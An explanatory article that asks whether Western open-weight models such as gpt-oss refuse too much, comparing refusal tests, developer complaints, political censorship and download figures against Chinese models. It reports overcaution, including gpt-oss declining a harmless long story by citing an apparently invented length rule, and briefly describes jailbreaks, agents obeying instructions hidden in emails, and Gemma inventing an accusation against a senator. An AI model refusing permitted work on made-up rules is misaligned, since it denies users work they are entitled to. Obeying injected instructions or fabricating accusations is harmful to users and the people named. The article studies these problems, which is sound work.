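# Are Western open-weight AI models tuned to refuse too much, and is that why developers use Chinese ones?

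## The claim and the developers' complaints behind it

Open-weight models are AI models whose weights anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model writes. The licence may be loose or strict, and the maker usually keeps the training data private. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code. Businesses and hobbyists choose open-weight models to keep sensitive data in-house, control costs, or build derivatives, which are new models made by training someone else's weights further. The best-known Western families come from American companies (OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi, Meta's Llama), with a few from Europe, such as Mistral's. The best-known Chinese ones are Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models.

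Most makers put a model through safety tuning before release, which is training after the main run that teaches the model to decline requests its maker judges harmful. A refusal is a response that declines a request and gives no substantive help with it. Over-refusal is refusing a request that is harmless under the policy being applied. For example, a web developer might ask for a test that checks whether the login form on her own site is open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form field. A maker's policy would normally allow this routine test, but a cautious model might decline because the request shares its vocabulary with an attacker's. A model that declines to write erotic fiction under a policy that bars it is doing what its maker intended, so this is not over-refusal, and a user who objects is objecting to the policy.

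Many developers say that Western open models over-refuse and that this drives people to Chinese ones. The complaint bundles three claims:

- Western open models refuse more than Chinese ones. Anyone can test this by putting the same requests to both.
- The extra refusals are unjustified. A count cannot settle this, since it depends on which requests the models decline and what harm the answers could do.
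- The refusals cost Western makers their users. This is a claim about cause, and it fails if people left over price, quality or choice of sizes.

Any of these could be true without the others. The comparison also depends on the topic, because Chinese models refuse, evade or slant answers on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government.

### The release of gpt-oss

Much of the argument goes back to 5 August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger model has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single 80 GB graphics processor, while the smaller needs only 16 GB of memory, which a good laptop has. Both carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. OpenAI was under some pressure to release open models. In January, after DeepSeek's success, its chief executive, Sam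 Altman, had conceded that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness (Fortune, 2025).

In July Altman postponed the launch for more safety tests, and Gizmodo quoted his reason: once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back." Aidan Clark, who leads research at OpenAI, similarly said, "This one can't be deprecated," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

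OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), released with the models, warns that attackers could train the weights further to get past the refusals or to optimise directly for harm, and that OpenAI would have no way to add protections or cut off access. Companies that deploy the models may also have to build their own safeguards, because the download does not include the protections around OpenAI's hosted products. Before release, OpenAI trained the weights further as an attacker might, and judged that the result stayed below its threshold for high risk.

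Neither point strictly requires a model that refuses more. If attackers can train the refusals away, the refusals mostly restrict people who use the model unmodified. There is still a case for a strict default. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a maker who gives users more ways to attack a model's defences must either start with more annoying defences or accept that they will fail early. In *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*, the GitHub engineer Sean Goedecke gave reputation as another motive, because a company can fix a hosted model after a mistake, but its name stays attached to released weights permanently.

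OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for its gpt-oss models, then used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. According to the model card, the aim was to teach the models "to refuse on a wide range of content". OpenAI checked whether their outputs broke policy with a metric called not_unsafe. The gpt-oss models did about as well on it as OpenAI's hosted o4-mini, and often better. But a model that refused every request would get a perfect score, so these results can't show whether the models refuse too much.

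### Complaints about refusals

The complaints began within days. Sherveen Mashayekhi, one of the users Mowshowitz quoted, entered lyrics from "Gangsta's Paradise" but could not get gpt-oss to identify the song or search for the words. It suggested other songs instead. The refusal seems more likely to reflect concern about copyright than about danger. In an undated argument on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, users complained about DeepSeek's political censorship and about gpt-oss. One of them, in *This model's censorship is insane*, called gpt-oss "utterly paranoid" and said it refused even jokes about politics.

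A user called Theodophilus gave much more detail, including the full set-up, in *gpt-oss120b does not actually support 131072 output tokens due to openai policies*, which is also undated. Theodophilus ran gpt-oss-120b on a private server, told it that it could write up to 131,072 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and asked for a fantasy story of 40,000 tokens. The model reasoned for two minutes. Its reasoning found no explicitly disallowed content in the request, but estimated the length at about 300,000 words, roughly ten times too many. It then declined, citing a policy against very long outputs, and offered to write the story in instalments. With some rewording, Theodophilus occasionally got around 15,000 tokens of what the post calls decent prose.

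This is a refusal of a harmless request, though safety tuning in the narrow sense may not have caused it. Theodophilus blamed limits left over from ChatGPT, where many users share the hardware. But one participant in the discussion thought it was good that the model would not generate hundreds of pages nobody would read.

The traceable complaint about refused security work concerns a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5. In a thread started by robber on the forum network Lemmy, a user called hendrik said he or she had asked the model for a story and got about 2,500 tokens of deliberation about safety guidelines, followed by a "safe" version. Hendrik also asked for an SQL injection test case, and the model produced a long argument against writing one before writing it. The thread is undated, but its participants compare Qwen3.5 with gpt-oss, so a newer Chinese model is showing the behaviour that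 supposedly drives people away from American ones.

Hendrik complained partly about waste, and users of gpt-oss make the same complaint. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before its answer, and someone who runs it at home waits for every token. Theodophilus complained that the model used up its working space going in circles over how to reject the request. In the Lemmy thread, a user called Tim reported using a modified gpt-oss-120b to cut down the wasted thinking, not for anything creative. In a thread about Goedecke's post on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, NitpickLawyer had noticed that whenever the model refused, it quoted policy "quite religiously", a habit that deliberative alignment would produce by design.

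Whether the quoted rules exist is less clear. On 6 August 2025 another Hacker News post, *OpenAI OSS Model Policy Contains Directions on Rokos Basilisk*, reproduced reasoning from gpt-oss that included a rule about Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes those who did not help to build it. The poster took the rule to be OpenAI's. It may be, but OpenAI warned that the chains of thought can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect its policies. The length rule in Theodophilus's transcript looks invented, because a limit of 5,000 characters appears in quotation marks, followed by a remark that this is not exactly the wording. An invented rule affects the user in the same way as a real one, but the fault would then lie in the model, and a more permissive written policy might not fix it.

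OpenAI has since built more models on gpt-oss, but the gpt-oss-safeguard ones are safety-reasoning models for judging text against a policy, so they do not resolve these complaints.

### Complaints about quality

Much of the early criticism was about the model's abilities rather than its refusals. VentureBeat collected reactions the day after the release. Kalomaze, a researcher at the AI training company Prime Intellect, wrote that gpt-oss-120b had less world knowledge than a good 32-billion-parameter model. Kyle Corbitt, an independent developer, found it great at the tasks it was trained on and really bad at everything else. Teknium, a co-founder of the rival Nous Research, shared a poem into which the model had inserted an integral. A month later, a blogger called Guive tried to use gpt-oss to reproduce an Anthropic experiment on misbehaving AI agents, and wrote about it in a post titled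 *GPT-oss is an extremely stupid model*.

OpenAI's own figures bear out the complaint about knowledge. On SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, with no web access, OpenAI reported these results:

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.8% | 78.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 91.4% |
| o4-mini | 23.4% | 75.0% |

OpenAI said it expected this of smaller models, which have less knowledge and hallucinate more. But phil111, a Hugging Face user whom Mowshowitz quoted, said that Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 24B, which are about the size of gpt-oss-20b, score between 10 and 12%. If that is right, size is only part of the explanation.

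Goedecke thought caution might also explain the weakness. He guessed that OpenAI had trained gpt-oss largely on synthetic data, text generated by other models, because a company can keep embarrassing material out of it. Microsoft had built its Phi models that way under Sebastien Bubeck, who then moved to OpenAI. Goedecke bet that Bubeck had worked on gpt-oss, and OpenAI does list him as a contributor. The rest of Goedecke's explanation is unconfirmed. OpenAI describes the training data only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and kalomaze suspected that if OpenAI did use synthetic data, the motive was copyright. If Goedecke is right, caution left gpt-oss with gaps in its knowledge that counting refusals would not detect and loosening them would not fix.

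Some of the disappointment may have come from faulty set-ups. Havard Ihle, who runs the WeirdML benchmark, scored gpt-oss-120b at 35.5% when OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosting companies, picked the host, and at 40.2% when he chose Fireworks. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, gave much the same reason when he asked users not to rush to judgment.

### Favourable reactions, and Lambert's doubt

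Many people liked the gpt-oss models. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good*, ran the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, on his Mac and was impressed by how much it did in about 12 GB of memory. A week earlier he had written that the best open-weight models now came from China, and he withdrew that statement on release day. He then qualified the withdrawal with a ranking from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which put gpt-oss-120b first among American open models but behind DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B, both considerably larger. The developer Taelin's first impression, after brief tests, was that gpt-oss-120b was smarter than both. On Hacker News, magicalhippo reported that the 20b model solved a database question that every other model of similar or smaller size got wrong, including Qwen2.5-coder 14B and Phi-4. groupfairnessllm, in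 *gpt-oss is actually good. even on less common benchmark*, found that the larger model matched OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on questions with several correct answers, but that 11% of the smaller model's outputs got stuck in loops.

NitpickLawyer went further and defended the caution itself, arguing that hobbyists may want freedom, but businesses with customer-facing chatbots work to control what they say and would rather have a model that is sometimes unhelpful than one that insults people. On this view, the complaints come from hobbyists, while paying businesses may want a cautious model.

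Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, which builds fully open models, welcomed the release as "a phenomenal step for the open ecosystem". But he doubted that it would do much to slow Qwen. VentureBeat reported that he cited Qwen's usability, performance and variety. Usability, interpreted broadly, could include refusals, but Lambert did not single them out. Within a week, Lambert and Brand (2025) gave Qwen most of the credit for a new abundance of open models in *Latest open artifacts (#13)*.

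### Gemma and Phi

There is little traceable criticism of Google's and Microsoft's models. A Hugging Face thread on the first Gemma 7B, *Is it a joke?*, online by May 2024, opens with the complaint that the model refuses "nearly anything". According to the user, just mentioning the word "site" made it decline, saying it had no real-time access. The same user also found it bad at coding and prone to repeating itself.

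Three generations later, a user on Google's developer forum made a related but different complaint about the E2B, E4B and 12B versions of Gemma 4. In a post titled *Gemma 4 IT EXCESSIVE safety brainwashing*, the user objects that the models weigh safety implications in nearly every prompt, which is visible in their reasoning, but gives no example of a harmless request that they declined. The post is undated, but recent enough to compare them with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a hosted Google model that the user found much less restrictive. Two posts by two people cannot show whether Gemma became more or less strict between those generations.

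Gemma's most public trouble came from making something up rather than refusing too much. In November 2025 Google withdrew the model from AI Studio, its developer tool, after Gemma invented an accusation against Senator Marsha Blackburn and provided links to articles that did not exist. Blackburn called it defamation, according to TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model after a U.S. Senator's encounter*. A company that has been through a Senate hearing might not conclude from forum complaints that its model is too cautious.

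There are hardly any complaints that Phi models refuse too much. In *Censorship*, GhostGate, who hadn't tried the models, asked how restricted they were, and the only reply was that Phi-4 seemed slightly less censored than earlier versions. *I Don't Understand This Model* criticizes Phi-4 more sharply, but for lacking popular knowledge and being trained too closely to benchmarks. One participant there writes that it "refuses to follow simple requests" but means that it adds unrequested explanations and repeats its answers, so a search for "refuse" would wrongly count this as a safety complaint.

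### What testimony can establish

These reports are good evidence of which tasks go wrong and for whom. The people who complain tend to run models on their own machines and want long fiction, jokes, song lyrics, or an answer without a preamble about policy. When they publish the prompt and settings, as Theodophilus did, anyone can repeat the test.

Developers' complaints are poor evidence of how often models refuse harmless requests, because people post when a model annoys them and rarely when it answers. Refusal tests measure the rate by counting refusals as a share of all the requests in the test.

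They also don't show how many users switched, or why. The closest example of switching is in the Lemmy thread, where a user called zaidka tried a small Qwen3.5 model for a few hours of coding and thought it might be preferable to gpt-oss-120b. Zaidka was impressed by how well it worked for its size and did not mention refusals. Developers who objected to the refusals could modify the American model and keep using it, as Tim did with gpt-oss-120b and as Theodophilus predicted others would do.

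## Refusal rates of Western and Chinese models in tests

Some American open-weight models refuse more often than Chinese ones, but the size of the gap depends on the request. In the broadest recent comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Muse Glimmer refused just over 4% of ordinary requests, about twice the typical rate for the Chinese models. Three other American models refused ordinary requests about as often as the Chinese ones. Every American model refused harmful requests more often than every Chinese one.

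### How a refusal test works

A tester collects harmless and harmful prompts and sends them to each model. A judge, usually another AI model, labels each response as an answer, a refusal or something in between. The tester's policy determines which responses count as errors, either over-refusal (refusing a harmless prompt) or answering a harmful one. A stricter policy puts more prompts in the harmful group, so the same refusal can be an error in one test and correct in another.

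The broadest comparison is in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the American company published in November with its first open-weight model, Beam. Reflection tested Beam alongside four other American models and eight Chinese ones. Its vendors supplied 100 human-written conversations in each of 15 harm categories, such as biological weapons, fraud and copyright. Annotators sorted every request into one of four levels: clearly harmless, grey-area but permissible, grey-area but harmful, and clearly harmful. In about half the conversations, the user tries to get around the model's defences.

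The judge separates refusals from pivots, in which the model helps with something else, for example by offering safety resources. Reflection treats both as correct for harmful requests and as errors for harmless ones. It also counts any attempt to answer a harmful request as a failure, even if the model leaves out the dangerous details. To check the judge, Reflection had people label 600 responses, and the judge's labels matched the majority label 91.5% of the time.

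### Ordinary requests

Reflection estimated how often models refuse in normal use by testing them on a random sample of 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The table shows how many of these prompts each model refused. It also shows how often each model refused or pivoted on harmful requests, averaged across the harm categories, and how often it went along with a malicious user when using tools to carry out tasks as an agent.

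| Model | Country | Ordinary prompts refused | Harmful requests refused or pivoted | Harmful agent tasks complied with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | US | 4.3% | 84% | 47.0% |
| Muse Glimmer | US | 4.2% | 86% | 18.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | US | 2.7% | 81% | 44.1% |
| Beam | US | 2.3% | 89% | 14.5% |
| Inkling 1T | US | 2.1% | 79% | 37.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 2.6% | 72% | 23.3% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 2.4% | 75% | 7.0% |
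| Qwen 3.8 Max | China | 2.3% | 76% (no copyright result) | 12.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 2.2% | 65% | 21.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 2.2% | 73% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 2.0% | 46% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 1.7% | 56% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 1.7% | 70% | 4.4% |

Out of 100,000 prompts, gpt-oss-120b refused about 4,300 and Qwen 3.8 Max about 2,300. Someone who switched from gpt-oss-120b to Qwen would see about one fewer refusal in every 50 requests. Part of the difference is stylistic, because Qwen more often pivots instead of refusing outright. If pivots count as refusals, the gap shrinks from 2,000 prompts to 1,600.

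The American and Chinese models' refusal rates overlapped. Inkling, an American model, refused less often than five of the eight Chinese models. The American models' average refusal rate was about one percentage point higher, mostly because of gpt-oss-120b and Muse Glimmer.

These rates count all refusals, including any that were justified. Reflection used a version of WildChat that leaves out toxic prompts, but some of the remaining prompts may still violate a reasonable policy. The sample also reflects what people ask a general chatbot, so it contains few requests for 40,000-token stories or security tests. If a model handles those requests badly, its overall refusal rate will barely change.

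Reflection's results for its own model, Beam, vary widely by subject. Beam refused only 2.3% of the WildChat prompts, but in the harm categories it failed to comply with about 12% of clearly harmless requests and 29% of permissible grey-area ones. A security researcher or a crime novelist could therefore be refused much more often than the average user, which may be why the complaints are so much stronger than you would expect from a refusal rate of 2 to 4%.

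### Harmful requests

The difference between American and Chinese models is much clearer for harmful requests. The American models refused or pivoted on 79 to 89% of them, and the Chinese models on 46 to 76%. The gap varies by category. On cyberattacks, the rate was 81.2% for gpt-oss-120b, 79.6% for Qwen 3.8 Max, and 48.8% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On copyright, gpt-oss-120b had the highest rate of all the models, 88.5%, which fits the user's complaint that it would not identify a song from its lyrics.

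A year earlier, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, had found a larger gap. It tested three DeepSeek models in 2025 using a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past refusals. CAISI reported that the most secure of the three, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

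For biology, Reflection used BioTIER, a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It has 144 benign prompts and 398 high-risk ones that a model should refuse to answer for a general user. Every model answered at least 97% of the benign prompts. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the high-risk ones, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. No other model refused more than 35.9%, including the American models Nemotron and Inkling. So three American companies made their models much stricter about dangerous biology without making them refuse many harmless questions, at least as SecureBio defines harmless.

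Of the high-risk prompts, 149 concern legitimate research that someone could exploit. Beam refused 67.3% of these, slightly more than the 62.9% it refused among prompts about catastrophic harm. Under SecureBio's policy, both kinds of refusal count as successes, but many biologists with a good reason to ask might consider some of them over-refusals.

The same problem affects Reflection's own policy, which treats graphic sexual content as harmful even when it involves only adults. In that category, Beam refused or pivoted 96.0% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 90.1% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 50.5%. Someone writing erotic fiction would rank the three in the opposite order. Reflection also sells Beam, which competes with the other models, and wrote the policy under which Beam has the highest refusal rate for harmful requests. But it published several results that favour its Chinese competitors, especially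 results for agents.

### Agents

A model that refuses harmful questions in chat may still do harmful things as an agent. In Reflection's agent test, a simulated user starts with a legitimate task, then pushes the model towards a harmful goal for up to 15 turns. gpt-oss-120b complied in 47.0% of these tests and Kimi K3 in 7.0%, although gpt-oss-120b had refused more harmful requests than Kimi K3 in chat. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is also Chinese, did worst of all, so country of origin doesn't explain the results.

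Reflection also hid instructions in emails and other material that an agent reads while working. In one set of tests, gpt-oss-120b carried out the attacker's instructions 32.5% of the time, and Kimi K3 never did. Reflection used one fixed attack and its own agent software, so a different attack might produce a different ranking. Still, OpenAI's model refused ordinary prompts most often and was among the least resistant to misuse as an agent.

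Reflection left weapons and offensive hacking out of the agent test, so Kimi K3's 7.0% does not mean that it is safe in general. In joint tests with the UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws.

The wording of a request seems to strongly affect whether a model refuses it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the Chinese model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking questions, but never refused in ten tasks that required it to build a working exploit without any malicious framing. Many legitimate security researchers and many attackers would want a model that accepts such tasks.

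### How training creates and reduces over-refusal

Reflection's training record shows that over-refusal rose and fell within one project. Reflection first trained a separate copy of the model as a safety teacher, using example answers to harmful requests and to harmless ones that look harmful. It found many of the examples by searching for prompts that earlier versions had handled wrongly.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the teacher answered new requests and a judge rewarded it for refusing harmful ones and answering harmless ones. There were five harmful requests for every harmless one, which may have made the teacher more likely to refuse. After this stage, the teacher refused 8.3% more harmful requests than before but complied with 10.5% fewer harmless ones (relative changes, not percentage points).

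Reflection then trained the final model to imitate both the safety teacher and another teacher trained for reasoning, coding and similar skills. This stage, called distillation, raised harmless compliance by 9.9% and lowered harmful refusal by 4.4%. Together, the two stages increased correct refusals by about 3.5% and reduced harmless compliance by about 1.6%. Refusals also rose and then fell in Reflection's earlier training rounds. If a company released a model straight after the refusal training, its users would get the over-refusal without the later correction.

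Model size also affected over-refusal. In an early experiment, Reflection increased the safety teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or method. Over-refusal fell by 48.7%, but correct responses to harmful requests also fell by 3.1%. A larger model is presumably better at distinguishing dangerous requests from those that only sound dangerous. If so, a 20-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop may be harder to tune, though Reflection compared only two sizes, both far larger.

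### Earlier tests

Tests at the time of gpt-oss's release gave some support to the complaint about it. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a family of models from Nous Research and a refusal benchmark. The benchmark has 166 prompts of kinds that leading models usually refuse. A higher score means fewer refusals, except on prompts about harm to minors, human trafficking and self-harm, where refusing earns points. gpt-oss-120b scored 5.6, compared with 28.1 for DeepSeek V3 and 57.1 for Nous's own Hermes 4.

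Those prompts came from categories that leading models refuse, so the benchmark measures permissiveness rather than over-refusal. Even in 2025, the scores of Western and Chinese models overlapped, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 21.7 and DeepSeek R1 at 16.7. A model's settings could matter as much as its maker's country. The largest Qwen3 model scored 34.3 when it reasoned before answering and 15.3 when it didn't.

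Refusal rates also change quickly between generations. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 older Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on simple classification tasks while the models played people of different races, religions, genders and disabilities. When the task was to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time, Llama 3 8B refused 23% of the time, and Llama 3.2 3B almost never refused. The refusal rate of Qwen's 32B model fell from 17% in version 1.5 to zero in version 2.5.

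Gemma's refusal rate rose instead, from 0.2% for the first 7B model to 13% for the 9B model of Gemma 2. Almost all of the Gemma 2 refusals disappeared when the prompt did not assign a persona, so most users would never have seen them. Refusals also varied by task, averaging 14.7% across all the models for rating offensiveness but 1.4% for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which is cruder than using a judge.

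### Why a refusal rate can mislead

A low refusal rate can mean that a model judges requests well or that it refuses almost nothing. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between these cases for protein design. (Nous's benchmark of the same name is unrelated.) It uses 47 sets of three nearly identical tasks that differ only in their target: a harmless human protein, one from a more dangerous organism, or one from a regulated pathogen or toxin. For each of 19 models, the paper subtracts the refusal rate on harmless targets from the rate on the most dangerous ones. A model that judges requests well should have a large difference.

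Grok 4.20, a hosted American model, had the best result, refusing 3.0% of the harmless tasks and 81.7% of the most dangerous ones, although six other models refused more often overall. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, had the highest overall refusal rate but barely distinguished between the two kinds of task, refusing 91.5% of the harmless ones and 95.3% of the most dangerous. DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B refused none of the harmless tasks, but each refused only one of 75 attempts at prompts that any model should decline.

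Weidener and colleagues found no effect of country, but their sample included six Asian models and one European one, so they could have missed a moderate effect. The European model, Mistral Large 3, and the American open-weight model Nemotron 3 Super each refused 0.4% of the harmless tasks. Nemotron also refused 89% of the prompts that any model should refuse.

The results for Kimi K2.6 are hard to reconcile with Reflection's, in which the model answered nearly all of SecureBio's benign biology questions. The difference may come from the prompts, since Weidener and colleagues asked for detailed design protocols, or from their use of public online services, where a host's filters can block a request before the model answers. Either way, a single test doesn't reliably predict how a model will behave in someone else's work.

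### Political censorship

Safety tests mostly leave out the subjects on which Chinese models are known to be restricted. According to a study by Pan and Xu that Weidener and colleagues cite, Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions in Chinese much more often than other models do. But a model can answer with the Chinese government's version of events, which would not count as a refusal.

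CAISI therefore measures how often a model's answers agree with Chinese Communist Party talking points. In its 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese.

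The language gap was larger for Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested later that year with more questions. The model agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In a comparison that included a Qwen3 model, its score in Chinese was about the same as that of DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

CAISI is not neutral, since its job includes assessing America's competitors. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted." The figures are also getting old, and CAISI reported nothing about censorship when it tested the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro for capability and cost in 2026.

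Developers who download a model's weights get any censorship trained into the model, but not the filters in the company's own service. *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*, by the advocacy group Human Rights in China, describes both in DeepSeek's case: training that instils "core socialist values" and keyword filters that block sensitive topics. Tests of DeepSeek's app could therefore overstate how restricted the downloaded model is.

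Some evidence suggests that political views are built into the weights themselves. Willison (2025), in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, wrote that views on Taiwan's status are built into Qwen 3. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 by running downloaded weights on its own servers rather than using the Chinese companies' services. If it did the same for its censorship tests, the slant it measured was also in the weights.

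This hardly matters to someone who uses a model to write code in English, but it matters more for a history tutor, a news summariser, or a tool for researching Taiwan or Xinjiang, especially if the users write in Chinese. For those uses, a model that refuses less on most subjects could still be more restrictive.

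## Which open models developers use, and why

Developers now download, adapt and run Chinese open-weight models more than American ones. The Chinese models' capability, wide range of sizes and frequent releases probably explain more of this lead than refusals do. Chinese models took the lead before OpenAI released gpt-oss, and the gpt-oss models then became the most downloaded in their size classes.

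### Three measures of use

Researchers measure a model's use by its downloads, derivatives and token share, which is its share of the text processed on a service that hosts many models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) combined all three measures for about 1,500 language models, using Hugging Face data for downloads and derivatives and OpenRouter data for token share.

| Measure | Earlier | Early 2026 |
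|---|---|---|
| Total downloads, Chinese models | 97 million (March 2025) | 1.15 billion (March) |
| Total downloads, American models | 177 million (March 2025) | 723 million (March) |
| Chinese share of new derivatives | 10% (November 2023) | 70% (February) |
| Chinese share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter | 2.8% (late 2024) | 72.7% (January) |

Downloads are the crudest measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a bank that downloads a model once and runs it for all its customers adds one. Counting this way favours small models, and therefore Qwen. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had about as many downloads as everything from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

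Derivatives are better evidence of a deliberate choice, because someone had to pick the model and adapt it. But the count covers only derivatives published on Hugging Face, so it leaves out versions that companies keep private. It can also rise by 20 when one hobbyist uploads 20 experiments.

Token share is the measure closest to actual use, but OpenRouter is a small and unusual sample. It handles only 1–2% of the world's language-model tokens and over-represents open models, according to TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026). It also excludes anyone who runs a model on their own hardware, as people who complain about gpt-oss tend to do. A single release can also change the figures sharply. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, had 27.2% of open-model tokens by January.

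Because the three measures have different weaknesses, their agreement is more convincing than any one of them.

### The newest figures

Chinese models have kept their lead. In July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows that in August, Chinese open-weight models held seven of the top ten places in a ranking that also included closed models. Hugging Face (2026) reported that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on its site in the year to March.

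Many developers in South Korea, an American ally, also use Chinese models. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites a South Korean think tank's study of 1,845 models that local developers published between January and August. Developers had built 49.3% of them on Chinese models and 35.9% on American ones. In 2023 the Chinese share was 1.2%.

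Estimates of Qwen's lead vary by source. In August 2026 Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, while Hugging Face counted 151,448, against 82,506 for Google, according to Constellation Research. By the end of November Hugging Face's count had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. Part of the difference probably comes from how derivatives are defined. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives by one method and more than 200,000 when it included every model tagged "Qwen".

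Alibaba's claim of 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months needs similar caution. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, compared it with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, but those two figures came from Hugging Face, while Alibaba supplied its own. Alibaba's figure is also more than three times all the Qwen downloads Lambert and Brand had counted up to March.

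In August 2025, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), told The Economist that when a startup pitching to his firm was using an open-source model, he thought there was an 80% chance that the model was Chinese. People often misstate this as 80% of all American startups using Chinese models. Casado later put the open-model users at 20 to 30% of startups, so roughly 16 to 24% of startups would be using Chinese models. His 80% figure was one investor's impression, not a survey result.

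### Whether refusals caused the lead

The refusals of gpt-oss cannot have started the shift to Chinese models. Lambert and Brand date the crossover in total downloads to late July 2025, and OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August. The exact date is uncertain because they joined two datasets at about that point, using filtered Hugging Face figures up to 10 July and their own unfiltered counts from August onwards. But Chinese models had been catching up since at least March, going from 80 million downloads behind at the start of that month to 23 million ahead by the end of July. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek alone had 75.6% of open-model tokens in June.

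Refusals by earlier American models could still have driven developers away, and Llama 2 did refuse a lot. But Llama lost ground after it had become less strict, judging by tests by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues. Meta's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. Llama 3.2, released a month after the peak, almost never refused in those tests. If refusals had been the main problem, you would expect the opposite trend, although the tests covered only a few kinds of task.

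The popularity of gpt-oss is also hard to reconcile with the claim. Lambert and Brand ranked models by total downloads within seven size classes on 23 May 2026:

| Parameters | Top American model | Top Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Gemma 3 1B, 36.5 million | Qwen3-0.6B, 108 million |
| 1–5 billion | Llama 3.2 1B, 68.6 million | Qwen3-VL-2B, 206.8 million |
| 7–9 billion | Llama 3.1 8B, 152.4 million | Qwen2.5-7B, 133.8 million |
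| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b, 68.3 million | Qwen2.5-14B, 37.6 million |
| 50–100 billion | Llama 3.1 70B, 21.6 million | Qwen3-Next-80B, 15.3 million |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b, 37.8 million | Qwen3-235B, 4.4 million |
| Over 250 billion | Llama 3.1 405B, 20.6 million | DeepSeek-R1, 24.8 million |

American models led four of the seven classes. The gpt-oss models had been out for less than ten months, and the larger one already had more than eight times as many downloads as its closest Chinese rival.

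However, the gpt-oss models might have done even better if they refused less, and download counts don't distinguish people who kept a model from those who gave up on it after an hour. Some companies may also have put up with a lot of refusals because they won't use a Chinese model and had little other choice. Hugging Face wrote in March 2026 that Western organisations increasingly want commercially deployable alternatives to Chinese models, and it listed gpt-oss among the attempts to supply them.

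Another of Lambert and Brand's measures suggests that interest in gpt-oss lasted. They divide a model's total downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age. The score for gpt-oss-120b was 19 after a week and 20 after 180 days. The score should have dropped if the early users had given up and nobody had replaced them. The Chinese model MiniMax M2.1 did drop, from 4.2 after a week to 0.8 after 90 days. Automated downloads could have kept the gpt-oss score up, though.

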